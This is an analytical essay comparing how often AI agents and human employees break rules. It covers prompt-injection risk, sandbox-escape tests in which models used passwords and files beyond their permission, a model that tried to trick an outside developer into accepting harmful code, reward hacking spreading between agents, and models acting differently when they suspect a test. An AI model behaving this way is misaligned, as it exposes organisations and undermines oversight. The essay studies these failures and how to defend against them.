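An agent's failure rate can't be compared directly with a person's, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the agent. Suppose an agent falls for one in every 1,000 tricks, and 100,000 people use it. If an attacker sends each user's agent a random trick, about 100 attacks will succeed. But the attacker could get an account, try tricks in private until one works, and send that one to everybody. If it works on every copy, all 100,000 attacks will succeed. The agent's average failure rate over all tricks is one in 1,000 in both cases.

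If each of 100,000 employees fell for a different 0.1 per cent of tricks, practising on one would not help an attacker fool the others. Real people are more likely to fall for the same tricks, as the holiday e-mail shows. Copies of an agent also differ somewhat, because each has its own user, inbox and instructions, and because models respond with some randomness. Still, the success rate after 100 or 200 attempts matters even to a user whose agent receives only one hostile e-mail, because the attacker may have made the earlier attempts on other copies.

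Differences between people also help an organisation to notice an attack. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious e-mails and found that the reports gave the whole company effective early warning. If a phishing e-mail fools 100 of 1,000 employees, some of the other 900 will probably report it, but if a hostile e-mail fools one of 1,000 copies of an agent, the other 999 may not notice anything wrong either.

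However, OpenAI could send its retrained agent to all Atlas users, whereas the hospital had to train its employees one by one and gained less than two percentage points. An attacker who practises on a commercial service may also leave traces. David C recommends keeping detailed logs because early attempts often fail in ways that a company can detect.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement

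A company can also limit what a successful attack achieves. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two programmers: when a model reads text from somebody, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads e-mails from strangers would then be unable to make payments, since no company lets strangers do so. Test results also depend heavily on the setting. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases when it operated a computer screen, but VentureBeat reports that none succeeded in a restricted programming environment.

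The drawback is that people want agents to read their e-mail and then act on it. OpenAI tries to keep both abilities by having the agent ask for confirmation before it buys something or sends a message. This stops an attack only if the user reads the request properly, and people click on about one phishing e-mail in seven. OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to give it narrow tasks, because a broad instruction such as "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to steer the agent.

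Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich went further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out, which an ordinary program then follows. When the plan requires reading an e-mail or a web page, a second model does so, but it can't use any tools and can only hand back information. A hostile e-mail can therefore fool the second model without changing the plan. The program also tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks it from going anywhere it shouldn't.

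This puts some of the separation that David C finds missing in language models into the software around them. The system completed 77 per cent of a standard set of agent tasks with a provable guarantee of security, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84 per cent completed by an agent with no protection. The guarantee covers only what the agent does with its tools. A false phone number on a web page can still end up in the agent's summary, and the user may ring it.

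## Agents that break rules and employees who do

Agents also break rules when nobody has tried to mislead them. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program and gives it access to one folder. The agent gets stuck, finds a colleague's password that would help, and uses it. If the repair works, a test that checks only the result will count it as a success.

Companies try to prevent this by running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. Sandboxes can have gaps, so Anthropic tests what its models do when they find one. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used material from outside the sandbox, such as passwords or files, in 39 per cent of them. Mythos 5.2,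 released in November, did so in 3.1 per cent.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a second Anthropic test with over 1,700 scenarios. The agent gets a routine software task in one of 26 weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. The instructions may mention a deadline or the consequences of failure, but they never permit the agent to leave the sandbox. The researchers count how often an agent reaches outside and, separately, how often it uses what it finds in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

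| Model | Used outside material (first test) | Misused outside material (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The newer models still went outside what they were permitted to do in 21 to 32 per cent of the Siren scenarios. In most offices, an agent that opens a file without permission and does nothing more with it has done little harm, but in a hospital, opening a patient's record without permission is already a breach.

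Every scenario contained a temptation, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use. If one ordinary task in 1,000 offered a similar temptation, a model that misbehaved in 1.6 per cent of such cases would misbehave in 16 tasks per million. Nobody has published how often such temptations come up.

### What changed between the models

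Anthropic has disclosed little about what caused the improvement. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that the company has not fully established the cause, though its researchers think examples and practice tasks about respecting boundaries may have helped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the system card (the safety report Anthropic publishes with a release) for the November models and found no meaningful difference between its summary of the training and those in earlier cards.

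The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent shows that the earlier rate was far from a structural limit and that misconduct need not rise with ability. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Yet Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox about as rarely as Opus 5.5 did.

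Clearer instructions also helped. When the researchers named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one telling the agent to stop and say so if the task needed something it didn't have, every model became 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside it. Removing deadlines and warnings about failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points. But some scenarios gave the agent broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly, and removing that text cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Some of the misconduct therefore resembles that of a new employee whose manager has told him to do whatever it takes.

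Anthropic then combined the written rules with a tool for reporting security gaps and with "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three, the models reached outside in at most 3.7 per cent of scenarios. Yang reports that misuse fell to zero in five models and from 25.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5. This reduction is much larger than most training achieves, and it required no retraining. It may not carry over fully to unfamiliar tasks, because Anthropic had used Siren to tune auto mode.

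### Models that suspect a test

The main doubt about these results is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

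A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic used tools that partly read a model's internal activity to judge how often awareness of a test shaped a real choice. By that measure, it did so in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, according to the system card results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

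Mythos 5.2's misconduct rate when test awareness doesn't affect it depends heavily on whether awareness affects 43 or 96 per cent of scenarios. Suppose that the model never misbehaves when awareness affects it, and that awareness is as common in the sandbox scenarios as in these other tests. If the figure is 43 per cent, all of the misconduct comes from the other 57 per cent of scenarios, and the rate there is 5.4 per cent instead of the overall 3.1. If it is 96 per cent, the rate in the remaining scenarios is about 78 per cent, twice the overall rate for Mythos 5. cheema complains that the system card offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

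Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they recognise tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The published figures partly support the training explanation. Between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the share of transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice rose only from 35 to 43 per cent, while misuse in Siren fell from 12.7 per cent to 1.6 or less. Even if awareness prevented all misuse in the transcripts it affected, the rate in the remaining transcripts would still have fallen from about 20 per cent to about 3. This calculation fails if Anthropic's tools miss many cases of test awareness.

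A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. If it concludes that the people it is dealing with are simulated, it may treat harm to them as part of the exercise.

### Misconduct that affected real people

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking exercise with internet access and with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it tried to trick a software developer unconnected with the test into accepting harmful code. According to Scientific American, the developer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

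The exercise covered seven models and 122 runs. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs, compared with about 1 per cent for the other six models together. Among those six, only GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds, in a single run.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. They recommend treating such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a cashier who emptied the till and said he thought the notes were fake would also have to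 show why he thought so.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that the company found, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a hacking test. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then ran Mythos 5 from that point. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. Anthropic calls the conduct misaligned, but considers it narrow because the models were trying to solve the exercise throughout.

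The rate of such incidents depends on what counts as an opportunity. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. The rate across these was one in 120 million, but most of them probably gave the model no chance to do anything comparable, so one in 47,000 is closer to a failure rate.

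Neither figure describes ordinary office work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that hacking tests favour persistence and finding creative ways round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

### METR's review

Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 had given little warning of the incidents. In June 2026, the company judged the model's conduct roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. It had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low", and raised that rating to "low" after the incidents.

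Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate by arguing that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that is present in all situations. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

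METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

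Even a very dishonest trainee poses little risk to a bank until he gets access to the accounts. If METR is right, the same applies to these models, and expected harm will grow as they become more capable even if their failure rate stays the same. Alignment training would then have to improve fast enough to offset the growing severity of failures. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk was still low for Mythos 5.2.

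### Cheating that spreads

These figures all describe agents working alone, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) found that agents learn to cheat from one another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started to cheat also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

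A low failure rate in a test of single agents can therefore be a poor predictor of how a team will behave. If each of 256 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of starting to cheat, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one did, and the others could learn to cheat from it.

Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of agents can act less safely than one agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

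People behave similarly. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

Dishonesty spreads among people too. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Margarita Leib and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments with almost 11,000 participants who could earn more by lying together. Participants lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as the task went on. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham, 2018) found the same in real workplaces, among American financial advisers who had not chosen their new colleagues but gained them when their firms merged. Advisers who met a new colleague with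 a record of misconduct became 37 per cent more likely to commit misconduct themselves. The researchers estimated that each case led to another 0.59 cases, on average, through colleagues' influence.

An adviser's misconduct can lead others to follow, but the chain usually dies out because each case leads, on average, to fewer than one other. Cheating among agents may spread further. If a cheating agent raises each neighbour's chance of cheating from 2 to 44 per cent and has three neighbours, it produces about 1.3 further cheats, each of which may influence others. With two neighbours, the figure is about 0.8 and the chain tends to die out. The calculation is crude because some agents have several cheating neighbours, but it suggests that limiting which agents can see each other's work would help contain the spread.

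### How often tempted people cheat

The nearest human equivalent to a weakened sandbox is an experiment that lets people lie for money with no risk of getting caught. A participant tosses a coin in private and gets paid for reporting heads. The experimenter can't tell who lied, but if 62 people in 100 report heads, about 12 of the 50 who should have got tails must have lied.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, for *Preferences for Truth-Telling*. On average, participants took about 23 per cent of what they could have gained by lying. Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig (2019) covered 565 experiments in *The Truth About Lies*, some of them using other kinds of task. They found more dishonesty in laboratories than in everyday settings, and signs that journals had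 published an unrepresentative selection of results.

Mythos 5 misused its chances in Siren about as often as people lie about coins, and the newer models did so much less often. But a lie about a coin costs a research budget a few euros, while misusing a password can expose a whole company, so most people would presumably hesitate longer over the password. The participants also kept the money, while an agent gains nothing for itself beyond a finished task.

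Human figures also have a test-awareness problem, because people in experiments know they are being studied. *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Alain Cohn and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem. Research assistants handed wallets to employees at the counters of banks, hotels, museums and other public places in 40 countries, said they had found them, and left. Employees contacted the owner for 40 per cent of wallets without money and 51 per cent of those containing about $13. In three countries, the researchers also tried wallets containing about $94, and employees contacted the owner for 72 per cent of those.

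Employees who didn't know about the test failed to report between 28 and 60 per cent of the wallets, depending on the contents. If greed explained most of these failures, employees would have reported fewer of the wallets with money than of those without. Many probably just didn't get round to it, so much of the failure was negligence and only some of it theft.

### Rule-breaking and fraud at work

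Agents in Siren break rules to get a job done, and employees often do the same. Clay Posey and Mindy Shoss (2022), in *Why Employees Violate Cybersecurity Policies*, asked more than 330 remote workers to report daily for two weeks whether they had followed their employer's security rules. Two thirds broke them at least once, and on average they did so in one of every 20 tasks. When they knowingly broke a rule, 85 per cent of the time they did it to get their own work done, to get something they needed or to help a colleague. Only 3 per cent of the violations were malicious.

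This is probably the closest match to the agents, because both the motive and the unit of measurement are similar. Whether the agents do better depends on which of their failures corresponds to an employee's shortcut. If it is misuse, the newer models failed in at most 1.6 per cent of scenarios, even though every scenario included a temptation, while the employees broke rules in 5 per cent of their ordinary tasks. If it is reaching outside at all, the models failed in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios without written rules and in about 2 per cent or less with them. The employees reported their own behaviour and were working from home early in the pandemic, so their figure may be unusual too.

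Yearly figures for theft and fraud are harder to compare with the agents' failures, because they are rates per person per year, not per task. In Richard Hollinger and John Clark's *Theft by Employees* (1983), about a third of the American retail, hospital and factory workers in a large survey admitted to taking their employer's property in the previous year. Serious offences are much rarer. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) found new misconduct on the records of about 0.6 per cent of American financial advisers each year. If an adviser makes ten decisions a day on 250 days a year, that is 2.4 recorded cases per million decisions.

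If one task in 1,000 offered a temptation, the newer models would misuse something in six to 16 tasks per million, which is several times the advisers' rate. If one in 10,000 did, they would do so in 0.6 to 1.6 tasks per million, slightly below the advisers' rate. The advisers' true rate is higher than the recorded one. In the 1,921 cases of employee fraud that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied for *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the typical scheme ran for a year before anyone noticed, and the median loss was $145,000.

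Tests of agents for conduct closer to fraud do not give a better figure. Anthropic has observed agents altering records and hiding a code change in simulated workplaces. Its researchers searched widely for situations that would produce such behaviour, so the results show that agents can behave this way but not how often they do. On present evidence, the newer agents probably follow everyday rules at least as well as office staff when the instructions are clear. There is much less evidence that they match carefully chosen staff in avoiding serious offences.

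### What restrains employees

Employers can dismiss a dishonest employee, and future employers may hear about it. Egan and colleagues found that about half of financial advisers with new misconduct lost their jobs, although 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. A firm that screens out past offenders removes much of its risk, because people differ in honesty and a minority do a large share of the harm.

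Identical copies of a model have no such minority, so a company can't dismiss the bad ones and keep the rest. But a developer can retrain them all, and a test of one copy is evidence about the others. If a model breaks a rule in 0.6 per cent of tempting scenarios, a test of 500 such scenarios has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation. This advantage in testing disappears if the model behaves differently when a scenario looks like a test.

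The law also deters employees. Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. An agent has no career or liberty to lose, but a grader that reliably catches misconduct during training can make the agent less likely to misbehave. Once it is deployed, a company can log its every action and stop a harmful one before it takes effect. Few employers could watch their staff that closely, and most employees wouldn't tolerate it.

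That kind of supervision usually relies on a second AI model, which reads the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes as it works. AISI reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening in newer models. A monitor that accepts an invalid justification, like those Järviniemi and colleagues found in Mythos 5, will let the action through.

Many firms require two people to approve a large payment, because the two are unlikely to both be thieves. A second copy of the same model is a weaker safeguard, and Vaid's evidence suggests it may even imitate the first copy's cheating. The second approval should therefore come from a person or a very different model.

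Colleagues also report each other. In the fraud examiners' cases, 43 per cent of schemes were discovered through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Agents can also report problems if they have a way to do so. In Siren, giving an agent a tool for reporting a security gap cut the rate at which it reached outside by 7 to 33 percentage points, apparently because it no longer had to choose between exploiting the gap and abandoning the task.

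## Aircraft software and the limits of testing

Most offices could tolerate an agent that misused a password in one tempting situation out of 100, but aircraft flight controls must be far more reliable. Under aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" must be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole service life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the limit at about one such failure in a billion flight hours, based on all the aircraft of a modern type together making between 100 million and a billion flights that average about 90 minutes.

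The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the same figure differently, starting from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can occur at most once in a billion hours. The billion-hour target therefore applies to each kind of failure, and the target for the whole aircraft is looser.

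Airlines seem to meet the looser target. Vance gives a figure of about one fatal crash in ten million flights. If a flight lasts 90 minutes, that is about one fatal crash in 15 million hours of flying from all causes, including bad weather and pilots' mistakes.

### How manufacturers pursue the target

Engineers begin by listing what could go wrong and changing the design to prevent it or limit the harm. They then write requirements for what the system must do and specifications for how it will do so. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers must then show that the specifications satisfy the requirements, that the finished program satisfies the specifications, and that anything extra in the program, such as unused parts of a software library, can do no harm.

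Designers also have to assume that parts will break. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), includes a requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European text, recommends backups such as a second engine or hydraulic system, but warns that one such technique is seldom enough. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours.

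Manufacturers must assess modifications to certified aircraft. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby list the 737 MAX's flight-control software among failures in which components met their specifications but interacted in unforeseen ways. The process is therefore imperfect, but it allows faults to be corrected after they appear in service. They also cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

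### What a clean test record shows

It may seem simpler to test the software until everyone is satisfied. Suppose a system fails with probability p per trial, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The second line uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small.

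| Record without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2,800 test runs | 1 in 930 runs |
| 3,000 test runs | 1 in 1,000 runs |
| 20,000 flight hours | 1 in 6,700 hours |
| 1 billion flight hours | 1 in 333 million hours |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in 1 billion hours |

A chatbot that passed all 3,000 trials in a test could still fail 10,000 times a day if it handled ten million requests daily. In an evaluation of an OpenAI model, researchers looked for a form of cheating in 2,800 runs and found none. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite this evaluation as an example of current practice and point out that "zero is not a rate".

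Demonstrating the aviation target would take three billion flight hours, which is 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously or 342 years for 1,000. Driverless cars have a similar problem. Even if Waymo's cars had driven their 271 million miles without a death, that would not quite have shown a lower death rate than the national average.

People could not pass this test either. A pilot who retires after 20,000 hours without a crash has shown only that her crash rate is below one in 6,700 hours. Airlines trust pilots partly because many thousands of pilots with similar training have flown before them, and partly because colleagues, instruments and air traffic controllers catch most of their mistakes.

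### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether better statistical methods could shorten testing. They considered predicting a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as programmers repair it. In an earlier experiment, one program still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair, but on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level.

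To fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion, flight software that handles ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs. But programmers can't repair a bug until it appears, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the five other programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

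Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This works for hardware because worn parts mostly fail at different times, but programmers may all make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in ten billion hours, but if they share just one failure in 100, they do so once in ten million hours. By the 3/n rule, ruling out the second possibility would take 30 million hours of testing, or about 3,400 years. Butler and Finelli conclude that nobody can establish independence by experiment at this level, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. This objection is stronger for copies of one AI model that check each other.

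By Butler and Finelli's calculations, however, a system that receives one input a month but can process ten test inputs a second would need only about 16 days of testing instead of a million years. They set this case aside because flight software never receives inputs so rarely. Such testing is more feasible for language models, since developers can run many copies at once and failures are often counted per reply rather than per hour. A service that writes ten million replies a day produces three billion in ten months. Its operator could then measure a failure rate of one in a billion replies, but only after users had been exposed to the failures and if somebody recognised them.

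Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is only about 50 per cent. If every failure probability was equally plausible beforehand, the exact chance is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). They found that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps, but not enough to validate the most demanding targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

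### Confidence that comes from the design

Certifiers approve flight software anyway, and the safety record suggests that they are mostly right to. Their confidence comes largely from examining how engineers designed and built it. Suppose this examination leaves them 95 per cent sure that the software contains no faults. After n clean hours of testing, the chance of another 10n clean hours is then at least 96 per cent. Without the examination, it would be about 9 per cent. The testing adds only about one percentage point to that 96 per cent minimum.

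Testing then has to cover only the next stage of use. If a new fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that 10,000 hours of tests are enough, and the first year's flying becomes evidence for the second. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, objects that early passengers bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. Koopman accepts the method when there is good reason for the initial confidence.

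Engineers cannot start with that confidence in an AI model. Training determines how the model works, and nobody understands the result in enough detail to say that it contains no faults. For a language model, the starting figure would be close to zero instead of 95 per cent, because its developers already know that it sometimes fails. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can check in the usual way. The program that blocks oversized refunds is one such component. This approach is harder to apply to a driverless car, because a component that stops the car from hitting a pedestrian has to recognise pedestrians, which also requires machine learning.

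### Estimating rare failures in language models

AI researchers have looked for ways to estimate a rare failure rate without waiting for failures. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a query will get a dangerous reply, which they can do even when no failure occurs. A query that gets a safe reply today may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. They rank a small set of queries by this probability, fit a line to the ten highest on a suitable scale, and extend the line to a larger number of queries.

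Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the bad behaviour once in 10^8 attempts, and the worst of 10,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent halved as the number of queries rose a hundredfold. If it halves again over the next hundredfold increase, the worst of a million queries will produce the bad behaviour once in 100 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error across all their settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. The method also assumes that the test queries are of the same kind as those the model will receive in use.

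In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when one kind of prompt is both rare and unusually dangerous, because a small sample will probably contain none of it and the forecast will reflect only the safer ones. They therefore trained models to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also lowered the worst-case risk. The idea is promising, but a password game is very different from a commercial chatbot.

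The main alternative is importance sampling, which deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. If a modified model writes a certain dangerous answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make them more willing to do harm. They matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

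A single test can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions when researchers asked each one once. When they asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

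Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model fails after safety training by comparing it with a copy from before the training. They calculate how the training changed the probability of each word, then reverse that change and continue past the earlier model's probabilities until failures are common enough to count. They extrapolate from those counts to estimate the safety-trained model's failure rate. In one case, the failure was code that compared passwords carelessly, which can leak information through its timing. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured directly. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 graded runs, whereas the 3/n rule would require 300,000 runs without a failure.

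The rarest failures that anyone has estimated this way are much simpler. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often three tiny models would produce a particular word or fragment in response to random text. They measured the true rates by running each model about four billion times on each of eight kinds of text, and chose outputs with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested methods that had to estimate those rates from only about 65,000 runs each. One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the output and corrected for the search. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both groups beat plain sampling, and the search methods did best.

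Wu and Hilton were still interested in internal activity, because searching for an input that gives a chosen output can be hopeless. In their example, a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find such an input, but the probability of the output is easy to calculate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models in a follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that the search methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while the earlier method based on internal activity tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. A company worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

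These methods can help decide whether a safety measure worked, but they fall far short of what aviation certification requires. Estimates of one-in-a-billion probabilities exist only for single fragments of output from models with at most four layers. The methods also all need a definition of failure that a program can check.

### Whether anyone can write the specification

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI developers should write such definitions, as other engineers do. In 2021 he called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" ever made by a group of otherwise very smart people. In 2022 he proposed hundreds of pages of documentation setting out how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error to tolerate.

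Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He used to work at an engineering company where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They also understood the devices well enough to predict their test results, so a surprising measurement could reveal something they had missed, even if the device passed the test.

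Byrnes doubts that this could work for an AI that founds and runs companies. A sensor's job can be specified in advance, since it has to report one quantity every few milliseconds with limited noise. But in 1994 nobody, including Jeff Bezos, could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI that could invent one would be valuable because it could do work that nobody could specify in advance.

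Byrnes argues that an AI which obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions, such as not breaking the law, will find loopholes however long the list is. If the AI obeys the spirit of the list, "Don't do bad things" should work as well as 300 pages of rules.

Long documents of rules are still useful, because well-meaning people disagree about what is bad. A written rule can settle in advance whether a chatbot should discuss lethal doses with someone who says she is a nurse. Testers can also use it to decide what counts as a failure. Rules can change behaviour too, as six of them did in Anthropic's sandbox tests.

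One commenter on the essay pointed out that developers already do much of what Achiam wanted. A large part of safety work on systems such as ChatGPT is writing "a giant spec" for requests about topics such as biological weapons, medical advice and the model's own consciousness, and the spec grows as models become more capable. The commenter still broadly agreed with Byrnes about more advanced AI. Another commenter suggested aiming first for 99.99 per cent reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes accepted that this might be possible, but compared it to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain.

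People disagree partly because they have different AI systems in mind. A company can write down nearly everything that matters about refunds and enforce the most important limits with ordinary software. Nobody can do that for a business that doesn't exist yet, but employers don't do it for human executives either. They rely on the executives' judgement, the law and the power to dismiss them.

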